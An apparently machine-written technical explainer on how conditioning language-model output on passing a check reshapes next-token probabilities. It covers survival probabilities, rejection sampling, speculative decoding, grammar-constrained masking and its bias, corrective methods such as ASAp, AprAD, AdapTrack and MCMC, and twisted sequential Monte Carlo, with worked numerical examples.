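# How lookahead selection changes the distribution of generated text

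## How conditioning on acceptance changes the next token

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampling routine draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. In many uses, the result is then checked, as when a parser rejects malformed data or a programmer runs unit tests and keeps the version that passes. Lookahead selection means keeping text only if its continuation passes such a check.

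Selection of this kind changes the statistics of the text without changing the model. An opening that leads to failure more often than average is rarer among the texts that remain than among all the texts the model generated. The same holds for each later word. A short calculation gives the exact size of the shift. The only difficult quantity in it is the chance that an unfinished text will pass.

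### Tokens, prefixes and the chain rule

A language model works with tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. One special token marks the end of the text. The prefix s is the text written so far, and sv is the prefix with token v appended. The base model is the language model before any selection, and p always denotes its probabilities, so p(v | s) is the probability it gives to v directly after s.

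The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it. For three tokens:

p(x₁x₂x₃) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁x₂)

This is the chain rule of probability, which *Large Language Models* (2026) treats as central to next-token prediction. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the chain rule factors every distribution over texts in this way, whatever process produced them. The texts that pass a check also have a distribution, so that distribution has next-token probabilities too, which we need to find.

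### The survival probability and the reweighting

Acceptance, written E, is the event that a finished text passes the check. A text that never ends counts as rejected. The survival probability h(s) is the chance that the base model, continuing from the prefix s, produces an accepted text. For a finished text, h is 1 if the text passes and 0 if it fails. For the empty prefix, h(start) is the share of the base model's texts that pass.

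Suppose the prefix is s and the text will eventually pass. How probable is it that the next token is v? Bayes' rule gives the answer in one line:

p(v | s, E) = p(v | s) · P(E | sv) / P(E | s)

The numerator on the right contains the chance of acceptance once v is in place, which is h(sv). The denominator is the chance of acceptance before the choice of v, which is h(s). Writing q for the effective next-token distribution, meaning the next-token probabilities of the text that selection lets through:

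q(v | s) = p(v | s) · h(sv) / h(s)

*Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves this formula for text that must obey a grammar. The proof doesn't depend on the grammar, so the formula holds for any check as long as h(s) is above zero.

The denominator is an average. Before the next token arrives, the chance of acceptance is the chance after each possible token, weighted by how probable that token is:

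h(s) = Σ p(v | s) · h(sv), summed over all tokens v

Dividing by the average chance of acceptance makes the effective probabilities add up to 1. A token becomes more likely if its chance of acceptance is above the average at that point in the text, and less likely if it is below. If all the candidates have the same chance of acceptance, selection doesn't change their probabilities at that position, however strict the check is overall.

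Probability theorists call this construction the Doob h-transform. *Markov Chains from Descent Operators on Combinatorial Hopf Algebras* (2016) describes it as a very general tool for conditioning a process on a future event and traces it to work that Joseph Doob published in 1957. It is usually applied to Markov chains, which are random processes whose next state depends only on the present state. In the textbook exercise *h transform*, a chain must eventually land in one of two sets of states, A or B, and h(x) is the probability that it ends in A from state x, so h is 1 on A and 0 on B. The exercise is to show that the chain, conditioned to end in A, moves from x to y with probability p(x, y) h(y) / h(x), where p(x, y) is the original transition probability. A language model fits this setting exactly if the state is the whole prefix, A is the set of accepted texts, and B is the set of rejected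 texts.

A check can also give a text a score instead of accepting or rejecting it. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) multiply the base model's probability of each whole text by a non-negative score and renormalise. The formula for the next token stays the same, except that the expected score of the finished text replaces h. If the only scores are 0 for rejected texts and 1 for accepted ones, the result is exactly the base model's distribution conditioned on acceptance.

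### What happens to a whole text

Multiplying the effective probabilities along a text gives a simple result. Each token contributes its base probability times a ratio of survival probabilities:

h(x₁)/h(start) · h(x₁x₂)/h(x₁) · h(x₁x₂x₃)/h(x₁x₂) · …

Each numerator except the last cancels with the next denominator, leaving only the last numerator and the first denominator. The last numerator is 1 for an accepted text and 0 for a rejected one, so an accepted text x has probability p(x)/h(start) and a rejected text has probability zero.

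Exact conditioning therefore multiplies the probability of every accepted text by the same factor. If the base model makes one accepted proof three times as probable as another, the first is still three times as probable after selection. An elegant proof gains no advantage over a clumsy one unless the check measures elegance.

### A worked example

Suppose the first token of a text can only be A or B. The base model chooses A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Texts that begin with A pass the check one time in ten, and texts that begin with B pass six times in ten.

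| First token | Base probability p | Survival probability h | p × h | Effective probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The accepted mass, h(start), is 0.07 + 0.18 = 0.25. Dividing each product by it gives effective probabilities of 0.28 for A and 0.72 for B. B is therefore the more likely token among accepted texts, even though the base model gives A more than twice the probability of B.

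Conditioning on acceptance makes every accepted text four times as probable (1/0.25 = 4), including those that begin with A. The probability of A as the first token still falls from 0.7 to 0.28, because nine in ten of the texts beginning with A are rejected. In an accepted text that begins with A, the probability of the first token is multiplied by 0.1/0.25 = 0.4, and the combined probability of the remaining tokens is multiplied by 1/0.1 = 10. In one that begins with B, the two factors are 2.4 and 1.67, so the product is 4 in both cases. Selection can thus make an early token less likely while making the later tokens that lead from it to an accepted text more likely.

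The constant 1/h(start) also determines how far selection moves the whole distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average, over the accepted texts, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old. That ratio is 1/h(start) for every accepted text, so the divergence is log₂(1/h(start)), or 2 bits in the example. Arnon and colleagues set out a chain rule for the divergence, in which the total for a text is the sum of the average divergences at its individual tokens. The choice between A and B accounts for 0.54 of the 2 bits, and later tokens account for the other 1.46. Over a text of 500 tokens, 2 bits average 0.004 bits per token. A check that one text in four passes must therefore change the probabilities very little at most positions of a long text, though a few tokens can account for nearly all of the change.

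A reader who sees only the accepted texts can estimate the 0.28 and the 0.72 but not the 0.7 and the 0.3, because a base model that chose A with probability 0.28 and had every text accepted could produce the same collection. The acceptance rate can't be determined from the accepted texts, so the reader needs another source for it.

### Rejection sampling

The simplest way to condition exactly is rejection sampling, which doesn't require knowing h. A program draws a complete text from the base model and runs the check. If the text fails, the program discards all of it and starts again. It outputs the first text that passes.

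The program outputs any given accepted text x on attempt k if the first k − 1 drafts fail and the k-th draft is x. This has probability (1 − h(start))ᵏ⁻¹ · p(x). Summing over all k gives p(x)/h(start), the same value as before, so the program produces the right distribution. It needs 1/h(start) drafts on average.

In the example, that means four drafts on average. Of 100 drafts, about 70 begin with A, and 7 of those pass, while about 30 begin with B, and 18 of those pass. So 18 of the 25 accepted texts begin with B, which is the correct proportion, 0.72.

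The version of rejection sampling just described is exact, because it keeps drawing until a text passes. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, are therefore too severe on this version when they list rejection sampling among practical methods whose samples deviate from the exact conditional distribution. Its weakness is that it can be slow, since a check that one text in a million passes requires a million drafts on average. Samples deviate when someone cuts the procedure short, for instance by capping the number of drafts and emitting a failed one when the cap is reached.

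The result also depends on starting again from the beginning after a failure. Suppose the program kept the first token and redrew only the rest until the text passed. It would still emit only accepted texts, but A would open 70 per cent of them, as it would under hard masking, which blocks only the tokens that cannot lead to acceptance. The difference between A's and B's chances of acceptance would not affect the choice between them. Two procedures that apply the same check and emit only passing texts can therefore produce quite different text.

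Speculative decoding uses much of the same vocabulary for something else: it speeds up a large model, the target, by having a small draft model propose several tokens that the target then "verifies" in parallel. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) accept a proposed token with probability min(1, target probability / draft probability). After a rejection, they draw a replacement from the part of the target distribution that the draft model under-supplied. Suppose the target has the example's probabilities of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and the draft model proposes A and B equally often. Every proposal of A is accepted, which contributes 0.5 to the probability of A. Proposals of B are accepted with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which gives B a probability of 0.3. The remaining 0.2 are rejections, which are always replaced with A, so the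 output is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, the same as the target's distribution. The test depends only on the two models' probabilities for a token given its prefix, not on what happens to the finished text. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), who developed the method independently in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, call the number of drafted tokens the lookahead, but they also recover the target's distribution, up to hardware rounding. A poor draft model reduces only the speed. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) gives the acceptance rate per token as 1 minus the total variation distance between the two models (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), which is 0.8 here. The guarantee that the output matches the target's distribution applies to the standard rule, which some variants change. *Efficient Adaptive Rejection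 Sampling for Accelerating Speculative Decoding in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a tolerance to the test so that more drafts pass, and *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions a widely used shortcut that draws the replacement from the unadjusted target distribution. In the example, the shortcut would yield A with probability 0.64 instead of 0.7.

### Why survival is hard to compute

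Rejection sampling discards every failed draft. A program that could compute h would instead reweight each token and produce an accepted text on the first attempt, with exactly the probabilities that rejection sampling gives. Such a program must exist in principle, even when the check concerns only the last word, because h(s) depends only on the prefix s. It averages over all the continuations the base model might write. Zhao and colleagues call a target of this sort non-causal because the weight of an early token depends on text that does not exist yet, but the weight uses only this average, not the actual continuation. A rule about the end of a text therefore always has an equivalent in next-token probabilities. A second model could in principle have those probabilities built in, which is the idea behind training on accepted outputs. Selected text can also look planned from the first word,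 even though the base model computed each token in the ordinary way.

These probabilities exist, but h is easy to compute only for some processes. *The Doob-h transform* shows a random walk on a grid, conditioned to reach a target without touching the walls, and finds h by solving a system of linear equations with one unknown for each grid point. A language model would need one unknown for each possible prefix, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁴ prefixes of length 20.

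*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives a small example, the probability that a text of a given length ends in the word "love". If tokens were independent, this would just be the probability of "love" at the last position. In a language model, the last word depends on everything before it, so the calculation has to sum over every possible preceding text, and the number of these grows exponentially with length.

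Pachet and Roy prove that a general shortcut for computing h is very unlikely to exist, even when the only requirement is that the text have a certain length. They take a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables and construct a model that first writes m random bits, which assign a value to each variable. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the model ends the text at once. If not, it writes one filler symbol before ending. Each next-token probability is easy to compute, because checking a single assignment is easy. But the probability that the text ends straight after the m bits is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ᵐ. Anyone who could compute h(start) for this length requirement could therefore count the satisfying assignments of any formula, which is #P-hard, and so at least as hard as every problem in NP. Rejection sampling is also impractical in general, since with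 50 variables and a single satisfying assignment it would take about 10¹⁵ drafts on average to get one accepted text.

The theorem concerns the worst case over a broad class of models, so a particular model with a particular check may be much easier. Pachet and Roy distinguish the easy cases from the hard ones. A requirement on the opening of a text takes no extra computation, since generation can start from the required opening. Requirements that can be tracked with a small memory are also manageable if the model itself has a small memory, as a simple Markov chain does. A large language model can depend on its whole prefix, and then even a simple rule about length or metre requires summing over possible endings. They connect this with language models' familiar failing of writing lines of verse that are one syllable too long.

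Arnon and colleagues examine this difficulty in text generation. One of their examples, which they credit to earlier work by Wu, is a number followed by its prime factors. A program that can work in any order produces such a text easily by picking the primes, multiplying them, and putting the product in front. A program that must write from left to right, with no memory except the text so far, has to factor the number it has just written, and no fast method for that is known. The same holds for any one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert, if the text puts the output before the input.

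A small change turns the factoring example into a case of selection. The base model writes a number and then two random guesses, both larger than 1, and the check multiplies the guesses and compares the product with the number. This check is easy to compute, but h is not. After the number and the first digit of the first guess, h is above zero only if some factor starts with that digit, so anyone who could compute h could find a factor digit by digit. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) state the general limit in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*. A model that spends only polynomial time on each next token (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length) cannot represent a distribution whose next-token probabilities are harder than that to compute. An effective next-token distribution exists for every check that some texts pass, but for some checks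 no efficient model can represent it.

In practice, the survival probability has to be approximated. One way is to look ahead with a model simpler than the base model, for which the probabilities of possible continuations are easy to sum. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) discusses using hidden Markov models for this and shows that they can miss changes in meaning. Replacing "coach" with "employee" in a prefix, for example, barely alters the simple model's predictions. Another way is to generate trial continuations, used only to test a prefix, and count how many pass. After token A in the example, 100 trial continuations would give about 10 passes, with a typical error of 3, which is enough to tell A from B. If the true survival probability were one in a million, 100 trials would almost certainly give no passes, and the estimate would be zero for a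 token that exact conditioning might still need. Reweighting also requires an estimate for each candidate token at each position. With a full vocabulary, that means tens of thousands of estimates before the program can add one token to the text it will keep.

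## Grammar-constrained decoding, from blocking tokens to weighing their futures

A single missing quotation mark can make a whole file of JSON, a common format for exchanging data, unreadable to a program. Grammar-constrained decoding prevents such errors while a language model writes. Before drawing each token, the decoder blocks any token that would make it impossible to complete the text validly.

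Blocking estimates the survival probability h crudely, as 1 if a token can still lead to a valid text and 0 otherwise. This takes little compute and guarantees the form of the output. But it gives a token that nearly always leads to failure the same value as one that never does, so valid texts have different probabilities than they would under rejection sampling.

### How a decoder blocks tokens

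A formal grammar is a finite set of rules that determines which strings are valid. A prefix is completable if at least one valid string begins with it. Suppose a grammar for JSON records allows only the values "active" and "inactive" in a status field, and the model has just written the opening quotation mark of the value. The tokens "active" and "in" keep the text completable, but "pending" does not. The decoder allows the end-of-text token only when the text is a complete valid string.

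To find the allowed tokens, the decoder runs a parser alongside the model. The parser tracks the larger structure, such as which brackets are still open, and a component called the lexer tracks the word in progress. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small language with three operators, bvand, bvlshr and bvor. After the model writes "bv", the parser's state has not changed, because the operator is incomplete, but the lexer has already narrowed the possibilities to those three names. The decoder can therefore allow "a" as the next token and block "x".

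The blocking itself is called hard masking. The model has computed a score for every token in the vocabulary. The decoder sets the scores of the blocked tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities zero, and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1. If h₁(s) is the total probability that the base model gives to the allowed tokens after the prefix s, an allowed token v gets probability

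p(v | s) / h₁(s)

Alpay and Senturk prove that every text that finishes under this procedure is valid, though a length limit can still cut a text off early. They also prove that two grammars with the same valid strings always block the same tokens, even if one takes far longer to process. Widely used tools such as XGrammar and Outlines work by masking, and serving systems often add speculative decoding for speed. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that this combination samples from the same distribution as masking alone, because speculative decoding reproduces its target distribution, which here is the masked one.

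### Valid text with the wrong probabilities

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a line of code. A programmer wants the rank of a matrix and uses version 2.0 of the Python library PyTorch, where the function is called linalg.matrix_rank, though older versions called it matrix_rank. The base model gives the old name a probability of 57.44 per cent, the new name 19.21 per cent, and matrix_power, which does something else, only 0.20 per cent. The constraint allows only functions that exist in version 2.0.

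Exact conditioning would remove the old name and leave `linalg.matrix_rank` about 96 times as probable as `matrix_power`. Masking instead makes `matrix_power` the most probable choice, at 57.70 per cent, with `linalg.matrix_rank` at 20.12 per cent.

The base model's first token is "matrix" 60.46 per cent of the time, and the decoder allows it because matrix_power starts the same way. Once the text reads "matrix_", the base model gives 99.59 per cent of its probability to "rank", which the decoder has to block. Masking rescales the remaining 0.41 per cent to 100 per cent, so matrix_power gets nearly all the probability that the base model gave to the old name.

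Masking divides by h₁ at every step, so it multiplies a text's probability by 1/h₁ for each prefix. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) derives this factor and calls h₁ the feasible mass. The total factor depends on the text, whereas exact conditioning multiplies the probability of every valid text by the same constant. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes three random bits and the only valid strings are those with exactly one 1 (001, 010 and 100). After an initial 1, both remaining bits must be 0, and each has base probability 1/2, so masking multiplies the probability of 100 by 4. The other two strings have only one forced bit each, so their factor is 2. Masking therefore produces 100 half the time and the others a quarter of the time each, although all three should have probability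 1/3.

Alpay and Senturk's example isolates the choice of a single token. The only valid strings are "a" and "ba". The base model starts with "a" with probability 0.6 and with "b" with probability 0.4. After "a", it ends the text with probability 0.1 and otherwise writes another "a", which makes the text invalid. After "b", it writes the required "a" with probability 0.01 and then stops. Both first tokens are allowed, so masking leaves the probability of "b" at 0.4. But the model produces "a" as a complete text with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and "ba" with probability 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004. Under exact conditioning, "b" therefore has probability 0.004/0.064 = 0.0625 as the first token.

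Masking and exact conditioning give the same next-token distribution exactly when h, the probability that the model's continuation after a token will satisfy the grammar, is the same for every allowed token. Masking weights each allowed token by its model probability p, and exact conditioning weights it by p × h. After rescaling, these weights match only if h is constant, so the strictness of the grammar doesn't in itself make the two methods differ.

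The size of the error depends on how much h varies. For each allowed token, the ratio of its masked probability to its exact probability is the average survival probability divided by the token's own, where the average uses the masked probabilities. The average is at most h_max, the largest survival probability among the allowed tokens, and the token's own is at least h_min, the smallest. So the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the masked distribution from the exact one satisfies

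KL ≤ log(h_max / h_min)

In the example, the divergence is 0.47 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), well below the bound of log 10, or 2.30. Alpay and Senturk also convert this bound into one on the total variation distance. The result, 1.07, is uninformative because this distance never exceeds 1. The actual distance is 0.34. A direct calculation gives a tighter bound of (√r − 1)/(√r + 1), where r is the ratio h_max/h_min. This bound is 0.52 when r is 10. All these bounds apply to one token, and the errors can accumulate over a text.

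### Looking further ahead

Masking checks only whether a valid continuation exists. A decoder could also account for how likely the base model is to stay on a valid path for the next few tokens. Let h_j(s) be the probability that the next j tokens drawn from the base model after prefix s all keep the text completable. If s is completable, h₀(s) is 1. If s is a finished valid text, it counts as safe from then on, so h_j(s) is 1 for every j.

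A decoder with a lookahead horizon of k weights each candidate token v by p(v | s) · h_k(sv). These weights add up to h_{k+1}(s), because surviving k + 1 tokens from s means drawing some token v and then surviving k more. The decoder's next-token probabilities are therefore

q_k(v | s) = p(v | s) · h_k(sv) / h_{k+1}(s)

Multiplying these along a valid text x puts each intermediate prefix into the product twice, once in a numerator as h_k and once in a denominator as h_{k+1}. The result is

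q_k(x) = p(x) / h_{k+1}(start) × the product of h_k(s)/h_{k+1}(s) over the intermediate prefixes s of x

With k = 0, every numerator is 1 and the formula reduces to masking. If texts have a maximum length and k is at least that long, h_k and h_{k+1} both equal h, so the factors are all 1 and the decoder conditions exactly. For horizons in between, h_{k+1}/h_k is the chance that the token just beyond the horizon keeps the text completable, given that the tokens before it did. A decoder with horizon k thus favours texts that pass through points where failure is likely k + 1 tokens later.

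In a standard test case, a model writes five random bits, and the valid strings are 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. All 17 are equally likely under the base model, so each should have probability 1/17. Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because it leaves the two first bits equally likely and forces four more zeros after an initial 0. Each extra token of lookahead halves the weight of an initial 0, since the base model has an even chance of writing an invalid 1 at each later step. The probability of 00000 falls to 1/3 with a horizon of one token, 1/5 with two, 1/9 with three, and 1/17 with four.

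A longer horizon doesn't always improve the result this steadily. Suppose tokens C and D are equally probable. After C, half of the continuations break the grammar at the very next token, and the rest succeed. After D, the next token is always fine, but nine in ten continuations break the grammar at the token after that, and the rest succeed. Exact conditioning gives C a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83. Masking gives it 0.5, and a horizon of one token gives it 0.33, which is further from the exact value than masking's result.

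Nie and colleagues tested short horizons on strings of balanced brackets with at most 16 characters and three levels of nesting, using a toy language model for which they could compute h exactly. The total variation distance from exact conditioning was 0.418 under masking and 0.290 with a one-token horizon. They also tried a version that needs less computation because it reuses the model's current probabilities instead of computing new ones after each candidate. It reached 0.359 on the brackets but increased the distance on three small JSON schemas, in one case from 0.575 to 0.622.

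### Running more trials

Another approach is to test a candidate token by letting the base model finish the text. Suppose a program draws a token, runs m complete trial continuations from it, and keeps the token if any of them passes. Otherwise it draws a token again. The chance that all m trials fail is (1 − h)ᵐ, so this rule weights each token by

1 − (1 − h)ᵐ

With m = 1, the weight is h itself, and the choice of token is exact. More trials make it less exact. In the earlier example, A has base probability 0.7 and survives one time in ten, while B has base probability 0.3 and survives six times in ten. With one trial per draw, A gets its correct probability of 0.28. With ten trials, A passes at least once 65 per cent of the time and B almost always, so A's probability rises to 0.60. As m grows, any token that can succeed becomes almost certain to pass at least once, so both weights approach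 1 and A's probability approaches 0.70, its value under masking.

The number of trials barely distorts the weights while m × h is small. If the survival probabilities were 0.001 and 0.006, ten trials would give weights in a ratio of 5.9, close to the correct ratio of 6. The distortion becomes noticeable once the better candidates pass nearly every time.

Weighting a token by the share of its trials that pass avoids this problem, because more trials bring the weight closer to h. Nie and colleagues measured this on the same bracket strings.

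| How the decoder estimates survival | Distance from exact conditioning | Extra model evaluations per position |
|---|---|---|
| Masking only | 0.418 | 0 |
| One token ahead | 0.290 | 1.4 |
| Share of 4 trials that pass | 0.047 | 43.2 |
| Share of 8 trials that pass | 0.018 | 86.4 |
| Exact calculation | 0.014 | 0 (computed in advance) |

The 0.014 in the last row reflects sampling error. Eight trials come close to that figure, but they need 86 extra evaluations per position, which is too many for ordinary use. The exact calculation is possible here because only 988 strings are valid. Nie and colleagues prove that computing h exactly is #P-hard for context-free grammars, the usual kind for programming languages, even if the base model draws every token independently.

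### Repairs that remember dead ends

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) were early to identify the distortion and proposed a correction. They call h expected future grammaticality, the chance that the base model's continuation of a prefix ends in a valid string. Their algorithm, ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures), starts with h = 1 for every completable prefix, so its first sample is an ordinary masked one. Whenever it finds blocked tokens after a prefix, it subtracts their probability from that prefix's estimate and corrects the estimates for all the prefixes before it, then uses the corrected estimates for later samples.

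On the 17-string test, ASAp gives 00000 a probability of 1/2 until it first produces that string. By then it has found the blocked tokens at every step and lowered its estimate for an initial 0 to 1/16, so 00000 has the correct probability of 1/17 in every later sample. In 100 samples, ASAp would produce 00000 about seven times on average, compared with six under exact conditioning and fifty under masking. But a realistic grammar has a vast number of dead ends, and ASAp has to find them one by one.

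Özgü and colleagues compared ASAp with masking on 14 grammars for formulas about bit patterns, allowing ASAp 100 samples on each. ASAp was closer than masking to exact conditioning on only three. Its divergence averaged about 0.35, against 0.16 for masking, and it took 16.6 seconds per sample instead of 3.0. On a full grammar for the database language SQL, one sample took about 84 minutes. Their measure covers only the valid strings that turned up in 1,000 draws from the base model, so it misses any probability a method gives to rarer strings.

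*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly perfect accuracy for ASAp, probably because it describes a different version. When that version meets an error, it removes the error from the distribution and restarts from the beginning of the text. This amounts to rejection sampling that never draws the same error twice. It is exact from the first sample, since removing errors raises the probability of every valid text by the same factor. In Park and colleagues' version, as Li and colleagues describe it, the decoder continues from the current prefix and applies what it has found about errors only to later samples.

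Starting again takes more computation when errors are common. Melcer and colleagues asked a model to write prose without a given vowel, which rules out so many tokens that ASAp used 321 model evaluations for each token it kept. It often hit the limit of 2,000 evaluations after a few words. Masking took little computation, but it often dropped the forbidden letter from the middle of a word or replaced it with a Cyrillic look-alike. Human raters scored the masked texts 3.56 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.68 for unconstrained text.

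Melcer and colleagues' own method, AprAD, backtracks only part of the way. After an error, it treats the existing text as a draft from a slightly wrong distribution and uses speculative decoding's acceptance test to decide how much to keep. With AprAD, the vowel-free texts scored 4.52 and took 4.2 evaluations per token. Some distortion remains because the method reconsiders earlier tokens only after drawing a forbidden one. In a test with equally likely three-letter strings, where AAC was the only valid string starting with A, the divergence was 0.384 for masking, 0.154 for AprAD and 0.001 for ASAp.

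Li and colleagues' method, AdapTrack, can replace earlier tokens even when the decoder has not drawn a forbidden one. At each new prefix, it adds up the probabilities of the next tokens that the constraint blocks. It then updates its survival estimates back to the start of the text and revisits each earlier choice. If the update lowered a token's probability from P to P′, AdapTrack keeps the token with probability P′/P and otherwise switches to a different one. In the PyTorch example, finding that "rank" is unavailable lowers the probability of "matrix" from 60.46 to 0.55 per cent, so the decoder keeps "matrix" less than 1 per cent of the time and otherwise backtracks to another name.

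We can follow the same procedure by hand on the 17 strings. AdapTrack starts with 0 half the time. Each time it discovers a blocked token, it may revise that choice, and it keeps the 0 with probabilities 2/3, 3/5, 5/9 and 9/17 in turn. The probability that the final string starts with 0 is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/5 × 5/9 × 9/17 = 1/17. Li and colleagues prove more generally that the complete texts explored during decoding keep the relative probabilities they had under the base model.

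They also ran the 17-string test with a real model, Mistral-7B, by asking it for five random bits. Over 100 samples, their divergence measure was 23.05 for masking, 19.87 for ASAp and 19.53 for AdapTrack. Each figure includes the same unknown constant, so only the differences are meaningful. Masking was 3.5 above AdapTrack, but if the 17 strings were equally likely, it should be only about 0.75 nats above exact conditioning. This suggests that the real model gave 00000 much less than a seventeenth of the valid probability, which makes the distortion from masking worse. Averaged over all 37 problems, the figures were 11.46 for masking, 11.90 for ASAp and 9.97 for AdapTrack.

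On 1,000 code files from GitHub, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B also chose the correct function more often with AdapTrack (49.3 per cent of the time) than with masking (35.6 per cent). In a related test with artificial prompts, AdapTrack needed about 20 to 60 per cent more calls to the model than masking, depending on the library version. Li and colleagues found that backtracking by two to eight tokens was enough for most of the gain. Function names are short, so a mistake usually becomes detectable soon after the token that caused it.

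*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) speeds up rejection sampling while keeping it exact, by pruning groups of invalid continuations as it finds them. In a small test that measured only efficiency, Özgü and colleagues found that the method still rejected 44 to 62 per cent of its attempts.

### Correcting finished texts

A decoder can also keep masking as it is and correct the output afterwards. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that repeatedly change a sample until its distribution approaches the desired one. The sampler starts with a text generated under the mask. At each step it cuts the text at some point, writes a new ending under the mask, and decides whether to replace the old text with the new one. Every candidate is valid, so the sampler can stop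 at any time with a valid text.

The decision uses the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which compares how probable each text is under the base model with how readily the sampler proposes it. The rule is simplest when the sampler rewrites the text from the beginning each time. Let Z be the product of the allowed masses h₁ along a text. Masking has inflated the text by a factor of 1/Z, and the sampler accepts a new text with probability

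min(1, Z of the new text / Z of the old text)

The sampler is therefore less likely to accept a text whose probability masking has inflated more than the current text's. In the 17-string example, Z is 1/16 for 00000 and 1 for every other string. The sampler always accepts a move from 00000 to another string, but accepts a move from another string to 00000 only one time in 16. The probability of 00000 falls from 0.50 to 0.27 after one step, to 0.16 after two and to 0.07 after five, approaching 1/17, or 0.059. Each step requires another masked generation.

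On program synthesis and sentence parsing problems, ten steps of the version that starts afresh reduced Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues' divergence measure by a factor of about 5 compared with masking. Versions that keep part of the text reduced it by factors of 2.1 and 2.4. According to the researchers' formula, the measure adds a fixed amount to the true divergence for each problem, so the true reductions would be larger than these factors.

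They also used the sampler for fuzzing, which looks for bugs by running a program on many generated inputs that should be valid but varied. For the database engine SQLite, only 2 of 500 unconstrained outputs were valid, which makes plain rejection sampling impractical. Starting from 100 masked outputs, the fuzzer reached 28.3 per cent of the program's branches in an hour. With outputs from the best version of the MCMC sampler after ten steps, it reached 33.7 per cent. Two steps gave little improvement over masking. The versions closest to exact conditioning did not reach the most branches, so accuracy was not the only factor.

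Özgü and colleagues' method adds a learned estimate of survival to masking and runs at nearly the same speed as masking alone. They found MCMC 2.4 to 20 times slower per valid sample than their method.

### When masking is good enough

A decoder already computes the allowed mass h₁ at every step, so an engineer can record it and see how much masking has inflated each text's probability. If texts have at most 200 tokens and the allowed mass never falls below 0.999, masking changes the relative probability of any two valid texts by at most 22 per cent. If the minimum is 0.99, the change can reach a factor of 7.5. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) likewise concludes that masking changes little when the model already gives most of its probability to valid tokens.

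A low allowed mass doesn't prove that the distribution is wrong. That work and *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* both measure how far masking moves the output from the unconstrained model, but exact conditioning moves it too. Suppose a model usually writes a sentence of prose before its JSON and starts with a brace only 1 per cent of the time. Masking forces the brace, which multiplies the probability of every valid text by 100 and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Masking distorts those relative probabilities when it blocks probability on the way to some valid texts but not others.

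This can happen even in short JSON. Using Qwen3-8B and schemas that allowed only 3 to 24 strings, Nie and colleagues found total variation distances between 0.17 and 0.68. For schemas this small, a program can list all the valid strings and compute h exactly, so there is little reason to accept the error. Nested structures are also vulnerable, because the base model may not close every bracket it opens. In the toy bracket test, strings generated with masking averaged 5.9 characters, compared with 2.8 under exact conditioning.

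In ordinary programming, the effect on average results can be modest. Melcer and colleagues used a constraint against invented function names on BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks. With the larger of their two models, the choice of method changed at least one of five outputs on about a fifth of the tasks. On those tasks, 22.1 per cent of programs passed their tests with masking, 26.1 per cent with ASAp and 25.9 per cent with AprAD. Over the whole benchmark, the pass rate was 30.8 per cent with masking and 31.6 per cent with each of the other two. Masking is reasonable for a task like this if a later test catches the bad programs, but it is a poor way to estimate each answer's probability under the model or to collect a varied sample.

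Exact conditioning is not always a useful goal either. When Nie and colleagues applied the bracket grammar to Qwen3-8B, the distance between masking and exact conditioning was 0.996, almost the maximum. But the model produced a valid string only about once in ten million attempts. The exact distribution then contains only texts the model almost never writes, and a clearer prompt may help more than a better sampler.

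Readers can't tell from masked output alone, or from any other collection of accepted texts, how often the base model would have produced valid text on its own. But if they can also compute the base model's probabilities for whole texts, they can detect the distortion, because exact conditioning produces valid texts in proportion to those probabilities. If matrix_power appears nearly three times as often as a name that is 96 times as probable under the base model, the decoder has not conditioned exactly.

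## Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which estimates survival during writing

Trial continuations estimate survival well but take too much computation for ordinary use. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo uses a function, usually trained in advance, that estimates a prefix's chance of survival from the prefix alone. A program writes several texts in parallel and uses these estimates to copy the promising ones and drop others before any is finished.

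Sequential Monte Carlo is older than language models. Engineers call it particle filtering and use it for tasks such as locating robots. Zhao and colleagues trace the "twisted" version, which takes future information into account, to statistical work from 2010 onwards. They credit Lew and colleagues (2023) with applying sequential Monte Carlo to language models, using information from at most a few tokens ahead. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues added a way to learn survival estimates for checks that apply only to finished text.

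### Extending, weighting and resampling

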